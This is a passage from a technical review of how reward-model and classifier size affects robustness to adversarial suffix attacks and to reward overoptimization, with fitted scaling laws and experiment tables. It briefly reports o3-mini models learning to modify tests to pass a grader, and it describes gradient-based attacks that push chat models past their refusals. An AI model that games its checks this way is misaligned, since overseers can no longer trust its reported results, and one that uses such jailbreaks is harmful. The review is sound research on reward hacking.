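| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two strings are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 |
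| Helpful | In which of two conversations the assistant is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 2 |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations the assistant is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 2 |

Each of the three attacks adds a short string of text to the input without changing the correct label. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. GCG uses the model's gradients to improve its string step by step, and the last column of the table gives the number of steps. BEAST builds a string piece by piece and keeps the most damaging candidates. To exclude ordinary mistakes, the attack success rate counts only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack.

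The effect of size varied by task. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference. Robustness varied less among the Qwen2.5 models. Larger ones seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suggest this is because the Qwen2.5 models span a narrower range of sizes and were pretrained on a huge dataset, much of which came from larger models.

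In a separate test on Qwen2.5's chat versions, Howe and colleagues found that size consistently helped models resist an attack that tried to make them answer harmful requests they had refused. The researchers think that larger models had learned more from the safety training these versions had already received.

### The tasks closest to reward modeling

Howe and colleagues built the Helpful and Harmless tasks from a 2022 dataset of preference comparisons, so these tasks come closest to what reward models do. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on Harmless, but size had no clear benefit on Helpful. On both tasks, each increase in attack compute generally helped the attacker less against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones. Together, these results are modest evidence that larger models are more robust to attack.

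The number of attack steps is more worrying because it suggests that preference judgments were easier to overturn. The team set the attack strength for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, using ten steps on Spam and IMDB but only two on Helpful and Harmless. One likely reason is the classifiers' low accuracy on the two preference tasks. None reached 75% on either, and a classifier that inaccurate probably makes many of its decisions by a narrow margin.

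The poor accuracy also limits what these tasks can show about scale. On Helpful, the largest Pythia model was no more accurate than the smallest, despite having about 1,500 times as many parameters. The reward models that Stiennon and colleagues trained became more accurate with size, and that improvement is the usual reason to expect larger reward models to be harder to exploit. Howe's experiment hardly tests that expectation, because its larger models were not much more accurate than its smaller ones.

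The classifiers also differ from reward models in that they read both conversations together and choose one. An attack only has to flip that choice, whereas a policy has to raise the score of a single answer. Even so, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from size in reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### Attack budget

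Attack success rose smoothly with attack compute for every model size. Howe and colleagues describe the relation with

log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) = a·log₁₀(C) + b

where p is the attack success rate and C is the attack compute, as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining the model. The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so the odds grow as C^a. If a is 1, ten times the compute raises success from 1% to about 9%, or from 50% to about 91%. If a is 0.5, it raises success from 1% to about 3%, or from 50% to about 76%. Larger models often had a smaller a, though not for every combination of task, family and attack.

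Larger models always take more compute to attack, even when the attack needs no more steps, because every attack has to run the model repeatedly. Larger Pythia models required more steps to reach a given success rate, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes required about the same number.

### Adversarial training and the balance of attack and defense

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attacks. In each round they attacked 200 training examples, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds it fell below 5% at every model size, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same robustness but used more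 compute overall because each round required more.

These gains depended on which attack the models had trained against. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against random strings gave much less protection against GCG, and it helped larger models less than smaller ones. When the team moved the attack string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. This matters for reward models because developers cannot know in advance which errors a policy will find.

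To compare attack with defense, Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. On a plot where both axes are logarithmic, the results for each model size fall roughly on a line. If its slope is s, then

attack compute needed ∝ (defense compute)^s

With a slope of 1, doubling the compute for adversarial training doubles the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. If the slope were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more, so if both sides doubled their compute, the success rate would rise above 2%. On the Spam task, the slope was below 1 at every model size tested, so attackers had the advantage in this sense.

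That comparison keeps the model size fixed. The lines for larger models were positioned more favorably for the defender, so a developer who increases both model size and adversarial training moves from one line to another, and the compute an attacker needs can rise faster than it does along any single line. If this continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates beyond the sizes tested, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

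A developer runs a round of adversarial training once, while Howe's attackers must use more compute for every input. This favors the defender, but the advantage could disappear for reward models. A policy that finds an exploit that works on every prompt, like the one-sentence response in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, can keep using it with almost no further compute.

A reanalysis of the Spam data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives some support for optimism about scale. The compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for one with 2.6 billion parameters. This is consistent with the finding that larger models use more compute to reach the same robustness, since the total still rises as the share falls. However,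 the exponent may be too low. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds, against attacks that strengthened only slowly, while the largest trained for 5, which probably inflated the compute measured for small models. Among the four smallest models, which trained for the same number of rounds, the data are compatible with exponents from −0.37 to 0.87.

### What "little robustness from scale" means

Although scale is said to bring little adversarial robustness, it does bring some. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) proved that the size of shift a simplified transformer can safely withstand grows at least as fast as the square root of its capacity, and the IMDB results show that the benefit can be large in practice.

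However, the benefit of size under attack is harder to predict than accuracy under most natural shifts. Spam and IMDB are both easy text-classification tasks, but under the same ten-step attack, robustness improved greatly with size on IMDB and changed erratically on Spam. A developer who had tested only IMDB would have expected far too much from a larger spam filter. Gains in ordinary performance from extra compute at the time of use don't reliably predict robustness either. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which mostly tested small vision-language models, found that such compute does not necessarily improve results under attack, though it can if training has prepared the model to use it.

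How much size helps also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the compute needed for a 50% success rate by 20 for a gradient-based attack, but by only 2.8 for a low-compute attack based on fixed templates. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a model 14 times as large.

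The attack budget corresponds to the amount of optimization that a policy applies to a reward model's scores. A larger reward model might therefore hold up when a user picks the best of 16 answers and still fail after a long run of reinforcement learning, so a comparison of reward models of different sizes needs to cover a range of optimization strengths.

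## The 2022 experiment on reward model size and overoptimization

Using GPT-3 models, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared reward models of very different sizes across a wide range of optimization strengths. They fitted curves to the gold reward's rise and fall during optimization, and measured how those curves change with reward model size. Much later work on overoptimization builds on their design.

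### A large reward model in place of human judges

The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The team set 10,000 pairs aside for validation and trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two even smaller ones did little better than chance and did not fit the trend, so the team left them out.)

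The answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as the better one, so the labels contained no random noise. The proxies also had the same basic architecture as the gold model. Both features probably made the gold reward easier to learn than human preferences are. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization.

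The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained on answers written by people. The team optimized it against each proxy in two ways: best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000, and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one step. Only one set of runs used a KL penalty. Afterwards the team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

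One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole sentence above "A sponge", so its scores are the truth only because the experiment defines them that way.

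### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measure optimization by d = √KL. They found that the gold reward R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how fast the gold reward improves at first, and β is how quickly further optimization erodes the improvement. The team fitted the coefficients separately for each method, so the β values for best-of-n and reinforcement learning aren't comparable.

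The square root appears because KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes to a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a more specific reason in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove that if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy that moves at most K nats from its starting point can raise its average gold reward by no more than K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). So even with a perfect reward model, the gain in gold reward could grow no faster than √KL, and the downward bend in the fitted curves comes from using an imperfect one.

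The evidence for the best-of-n law is stronger than for the reinforcement learning law. The team chose the best-of-n law's form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran best-of-60,000, or about 10 nats, as a test. The law predicted the new results well. They chose the reinforcement learning law after seeing all the data, and could only check it by fitting the early part of each curve and extrapolating to the rest. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the starting point. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but made the extrapolations substantially worse.

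*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning law to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The law fitted well, but a quadratic in d had a similar error, so the rise and fall is better established than the logarithmic form.

### Where the gold reward peaks

The gold reward peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, which gives

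d* = α/(2β), R* = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning it is α − β log d − β, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), R* = βd*

The last result holds because α − β log d equals β at the peak. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. Take α = 0.5 and compare a proxy that has β = 0.1 with one that has half that value:

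| KL (nats) | Answers sampled, n | Gold reward, β = 0.1 | Gold reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 6.25 | about 1,400 | 0.625 | 0.94 |
| 10 | about 60,000 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| 25 | about 200 billion | 0 | 1.25 |
| 49 | about 5 × 10²¹ | −1.40 | 1.05 |

With β = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats and is back at its starting level by 25 nats. Halving β moves the peak to 25 nats and doubles its height, but the curve still falls afterwards. A reward model that "overoptimizes less" lets the policy improve for longer before it gets worse. At 1 nat the two proxies yield nearly equal gold reward, so a comparison under light optimization would show little of the difference.

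Sampling 200 billion answers to a prompt is impractical, so a low enough β puts the decline out of reach for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, and the position of its peak is very sensitive to β because it depends exponentially on α/β. In another invented example, with α = 0.6, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 to 55 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.01 to 1.48. A small error in a fitted β can therefore put the predicted peak far from the real one.

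### How the coefficients change with reward model size

With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly independent of size, and the team could fit all the curves with a single value of α, so only β varied with size in those fits.

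The trends were approximately logarithmic, so each doubling of the parameter count changed a coefficient by about the same amount. Going from 3 million to 3 billion parameters takes about ten doublings, so each accounts for about a tenth of the total change. A developer who doubles the size of a reward model should expect a modest gain.

It isn't safe to extrapolate the logarithmic trend indefinitely, which would mean that β reaches zero at some finite size and the gold reward never falls. A proxy as large as the gold model, with the same architecture and noiseless labels, could in principle learn to copy it, but a reward model of any size isn't guaranteed to copy human judgment.

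The smoothness of the results is some evidence that the proxies behave more like classifiers under natural shift than like models under adversarial attack. Classifiers' accuracy under most natural shifts was similarly predictable, whereas the robustness of Howe and colleagues' spam filters varied erratically with size. But the spam result came from one task among several, and the 2022 experiment mostly used one set of prompts. Gao and colleagues report only visually similar results on WebGPT.

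Later work with much larger reward models found an effect in the same direction. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by lengthening answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

### The amount of preference data

Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β followed less clean trends with data than with size. The team varied the amount of data for a 12-million-parameter proxy under both kinds of optimization, and tried every combination of size and data for best-of-n.

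Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes learned almost nothing. Random guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The last two cases had the same number of training steps, so the larger improvement came from having more distinct examples.

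Past the floor, larger proxies generally improved faster as data increased. Surprisingly, they did not need substantially fewer comparisons to get past it, even though larger language models usually learn from fewer examples. Gao and colleagues note that this result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artifact of their setup.

Aouad and colleagues have since proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. When data limits the gain, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 12%. The useful KL budget also grows with log M. Their theoretical bounds imply that ten times the data supports between 1.2 and 2.3 more nats of optimization,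 so adding comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to make heavy optimization safe.

### The size of the policy

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy would find a reward model's errors sooner, as a stronger attacker would, by replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They got similar results with a 12-million-parameter proxy and with a 3-billion-parameter one.

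They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may resemble Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. On this view, a larger policy models the human-written answers it learned from more accurately but does not search harder. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later results are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak verifier, a model that checks answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of reference judges rejected grew at a similar rate for all three. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found an exception, in which an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked earlier than smaller ones when the reward model reasoned in writing before giving its verdict.

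### What KL measures, and why the penalty did not help

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach a given improvement and to begin overoptimizing. Each reinforcement learning step builds on the last, and KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, although reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two and eventually reached a higher gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human labelers, who rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO about equally at the same average reward, even though the PPO policy had moved further in KL. Ten nats of KL from reinforcement learning is therefore a milder test of a reward model than ten nats from best-of-n, so it is safest to compare reward model sizes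 within one method.

Gao and colleagues also tried several strengths of KL penalty in reinforcement learning, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, as stopping training early would have done. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

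In the comments on Leo Gao's online post about the paper, a reader pointed out that the two kinds of training must therefore produce different policies that happen to get equal gold scores. The team guessed that penalized runs need more steps to reach the same KL and exploit the reward model further during those extra steps. They were less confident in this result than in the others. It had recurred in other environments, but not under some other training settings.

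Most implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Later work has proposed reasons why it often fails to prevent overoptimization. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a policy can collapse onto a narrow set of shortcuts with little increase in KL if the starting policy already used them sometimes, and that a very strong penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried to keep the policy among the kinds of answer that the reward model had seen in training, which avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances than a KL penalty could. Distance from the starting policy is evidently a poor predictor of where a reward model becomes unreliable.

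### Reading α and β through Goodhart's law

The 2022 preprint connects the coefficients to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories of Goodhart's law. In the regressional category, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected gold score is

E[gold | proxy = p] = p · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

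If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold score, a proxy score of 2 corresponds on average to a gold score of 1.5. The policy's gold score is lower than its proxy score, but always rises with more optimization. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

This kind of noise cannot make the gold reward fall, so they attribute the fall, and hence β, mostly to extremal Goodhart, which covers failures outside the training distribution, such as overrating very long answers. On this reading, β declines with reward model size because robustness to distribution shift improves smoothly. They therefore predict that periodically retraining the reward model would reduce the damage captured by β but not the shortfall captured by α.

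The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms gives this account some independent support. It found that models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, so a larger reward model may learn something closer to quality.

But the fitted curves do not establish it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form when the error is normally distributed, but that strict selection can backfire when large errors are more common. In one such case, with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, picking fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. So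 the gold reward could decline because the proxy occasionally makes huge mistakes, even on familiar kinds of answers. A larger proxy might have a lower β because it makes fewer of these mistakes.

However, if the proxy's errors are independent of answer quality, a better answer is always more likely to get a high proxy score. Best-of-n then can't push the average gold reward below its starting level, whatever the distribution of the errors. A fall below that level would show that the proxy's errors favor bad answers.

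The 2023 conference version omits the interpretation of β as robustness and keeps only the regressional part. In the online discussion, another reader objected that the effects should not be so neatly separable. The reply defended the regressional part, at least under the stated assumptions about noise, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry". It is safest to treat β as a measure of how much damage a particular optimizer does. A lower β is good for the developer, but it doesn't show whether a larger proxy judges unfamiliar answers better in general or just has fewer extreme errors for an optimizer to select.

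Gao and colleagues say their experiment does not capture adversarial Goodhart, but that excludes only deliberate manipulation. Best-of-60,000 sampling still searches for high scores, and the fitted laws include the effects of whatever errors it found. Policies have since become capable of more direct manipulation. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3-mini models trained on coding tasks with a grader that only checked whether tests passed. The models learned to modify the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating approached 80%. The grader was a simple check, not a learned reward model, but the 2022 curves don't show how size would help against a policy that behaves this way.

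### Does size help only through accuracy?

Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. To test this, they plotted validation loss against the gold reward at best-of-1,000 for many combinations of parameter count and data size. They describe the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

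If the hypothesis is right, a large reward model has no special resistance to exploitation beyond what its better performance on ordinary comparisons predicts. Size would then only move reward models along a line, as it did the image classifiers of Miller and colleagues. Developers could also trade size against data. At the rates that Stiennon and colleagues measured for accuracy, roughly tripling the data would do as much as doubling the model. (Accuracy is not the same as loss, so this is only a rough guide.)

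The plot is a limited test, partly because best-of-1,000 amounts to only 5.9 nats, and two proxies with equal gold rewards at that point can differ later. For example, a proxy with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 and another with α = 0.6 and β = 0.141 both reach a gold reward of about 0.62 at n = 1,000. According to the best-of-n law, at 25 nats the first would be back at zero and the second would be at about −0.5. The plot also does not cover reinforcement learning, which in practice optimizes harder against a reward model.

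Later studies have found that reward models with similar results on fixed tests can behave quite differently under optimization. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each, then used each one as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the share of the possible gold improvement it delivered was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Under best-of-n, the gold reward hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another, even though some of the proxy-gold pairs had similar accuracy.

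*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared several 44-million-parameter reward models whose validation losses differed slightly. The one with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Such small differences in loss may be mostly due to chance, so we can't infer much from this about the large differences that come with scale. But the result does suggest that two reward models of the same size and nearly the same loss can have different weaknesses.

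Raychev and colleagues report the clearest case in which more accurate reward models did not lead to better policies. At every size they tested, reward models that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on a fixed test than those that answered directly. But the models that answered directly produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of model were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference in ratings.

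Part of the explanation may be that accuracy only measures how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n but can still be worse for reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Validation loss also reflects the gaps between scores, so it may predict more than accuracy does, but only for the kinds of answer in the validation set.

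None of these studies tested the hypothesis directly by trading parameters against data at a fixed validation loss. They varied the label noise or the training method, or compared models of a single size. Their results suggest that equal loss does not mean equal robustness for reward models in general. It remains plausible that it does for reward models that share a training recipe and a source of data, since classifiers stayed on their trend line under much the same condition.

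## Later training experiments with reward models of different sizes

The 2022 experiment trained proxy reward models of at most 3 billion parameters on noise-free labels from a gold model. Later experiments have used human preferences, reward models of up to 72 billion parameters, and reward models that write out a verdict instead of giving a score. In most of these experiments, larger reward models still led to better policies.

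### Three sizes trained on human choices

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran a close equivalent of the 2022 experiment on real preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per size and task.

On one task, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, the team optimized a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO under KL penalties of different strengths. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences, then scored the resulting policies. Its average scores were:

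| Strength of KL penalty | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (strongest) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.51 | 2.32 |
| 0.01 (weakest) | – | – | 2.25 |

The best penalty was 0.1 for the smallest reward models, 0.05 for the middle size and 0.025 for the largest. Larger reward models therefore tolerated more optimization and reached a higher peak, as in 2022. Under the strongest penalty, size made little difference. (The same penalty doesn't produce the same KL at every size, so these figures can't be read as points on the 2022 curves.)

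The ordering was the same for summarization. With the weakest penalty, policies trained against the smallest reward models scored worse than they did with the strongest penalty. Policies trained against the middle size had just passed their peak, and those trained against the largest were still improving.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the gains from larger reward models as modest and reports that larger policies benefited less from training against a fixed reward model. Judging by the table, a study might find only modest gains because reward model size matters little until optimization is fairly heavy.

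The pattern also extends to methods that train a policy directly on preference data. In these methods the policy is also an implicit reward model, so using a larger model increases the size of both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none under one of the three training objectives. But when the KL constraint was loose, even the largest model usually performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

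### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

For *Nemotron-Cascade*, developers at NVIDIA trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs. They then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same reinforcement learning recipe. They evaluated the policies without a gold model, using math and coding problems and ArenaHard, a chat benchmark on which a language model compares answers.

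The 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy on a version of ArenaHard that adjusts for style. The score of the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model depended heavily on whether the benchmark adjusted for style. Together with the growth in answer length during training, this suggests that much of that policy's apparent improvement was stylistic. The policy trained with the largest reward model was also about 3% more accurate on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. On coding, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%.

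Training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model was also unstable. In the developers' first setup, the best policy before training collapsed came at step 350. Averaging the loss within each answer before averaging across answers delayed this to step 550, and compressing extreme rewards delayed it to step 950. Compressing rewards raised the ordinary ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-adjusted score fell from 46.6 to 45.8 and AIME 2025 accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.2%. These differences are small, but they suggest that longer training against a weak reward model mostly improved style.

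With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these changes or any KL penalty. The developers showed this with a different, 8-billion-parameter policy, so comparing the two sets of runs does not isolate the effect of reward model size.

The developers also limited what the reward model had to judge. They had found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or collapse, so they used only prompts from the preference dataset. They removed math and competitive programming prompts as well, after an early run that included math lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by 2%. The good results at 72 billion parameters therefore come from conditions that favor the reward model.

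Even so, training against the largest reward model lowered scores by 12 to 21 points on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey exact instructions such as word limits. The developers partly blame the reward model for favoring qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict instructions. Later training, including a stage that used automatic checks of such instructions, raised the two final models' scores to about 12 and 19 points above their levels before training against the reward model.

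The successor project, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses a 235-billion-parameter reward model that reasons in writing before it scores answers. The developers still adjust its rewards for length and add a bonus for answers that are both good and concise, so the project doesn't test whether size alone would keep answers short. These adjustments don't show that the larger reward model was being exploited, because their stated aim is to limit the number of tokens the policy uses.

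### How much optimization more data can support

Developers can also collect more comparisons, but the √min{log M, K} law of Aouad and colleagues implies slow gains. The logarithm is easiest to understand in their simplified model.

Suppose that all possible answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of the answers are relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the best a policy can do is to pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the average. Combining this with the limit of σ√(2K) from the KL budget gives

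gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The team also constructed a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this bound. To see how slowly the bound grows, take an invented value of 1% for p:

| Comparisons, M | Largest possible gain | KL beyond which the bound stops rising | Equivalent best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats | n ≈ 550 |
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats | n ≈ 5,400 |
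| 1,000,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats | n ≈ 54,000 |

Ten times as many comparisons can support at most about ten times as many samples. Samples cost much less than human comparisons, so a developer can easily draw more samples than the comparisons can support.

The bound holds for a proxy of any size, because it limits what can be learned from the comparisons. But size could still help. The theory assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, whereas a language model can judge unfamiliar answers using what it learned in pretraining. Larger models presumably do this better.

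A 70-billion-parameter gold model from the Llama family labeled 300 pairs of answers for each of up to 1,000 prompts, producing 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the team took 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

The square root of log M fitted the results well at every size, but slightly less well for larger proxies. R² was 0.992 for the smallest, 0.989 for the middle one and 0.972 for the largest. Plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy (0.990), but the square-root form was significantly better for the other two. Growth proportional to √M fitted poorly for the smallest proxy (0.80) and worse for the largest (0.72). This suggests that the largest proxy got more of its gain from the first comparisons and leveled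 off sooner than the smallest. These figures describe only the shape of the curves, so they don't show whether larger proxies reached a higher gold reward.

The same pattern appeared when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, although the fits were looser. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports a roughly similar result at a much larger scale. Starting its 72-billion-parameter reward model from a version already trained on 15 million preferences helped early in training, but the version without that earlier training eventually caught up and did slightly better on a standard benchmark.

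Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a method that reweights existing answers to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They did not train any policies, and neither method can find an exploit that the starting policy would almost never write. They also located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer can't do in practice.

### Judges that write a verdict

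Some newer reward models take two answers as input and output text saying which is better. Raychev and colleagues trained models of this kind, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to compare short stories. They labeled the training pairs with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had been trained on Reddit votes and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

The team trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using online direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other. The process repeats with new stories as the policy changes. The team measured progress with Elo ratings computed from the gold judge's comparisons. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

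Policies trained with larger judges performed better. When judges gave a verdict directly, the highest gold rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy was 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Increasing the judge's size therefore helped even when it was already larger than the policy. In a fit across 16 combinations of judge and policy, each doubling of a direct judge's size adds about 136 points to the policy's rating, enough to win 69% of comparisons. Because the fit has six coefficients and 16 data points, it describes these runs but may not predict others.

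Other judges, which reasoned in writing before their verdict, were more accurate on fixed data but usually trained worse policies. The table shows how far the peak gold rating of policies trained by direct judges exceeded that of policies trained by reasoning judges:

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Lead with direct judges (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
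| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

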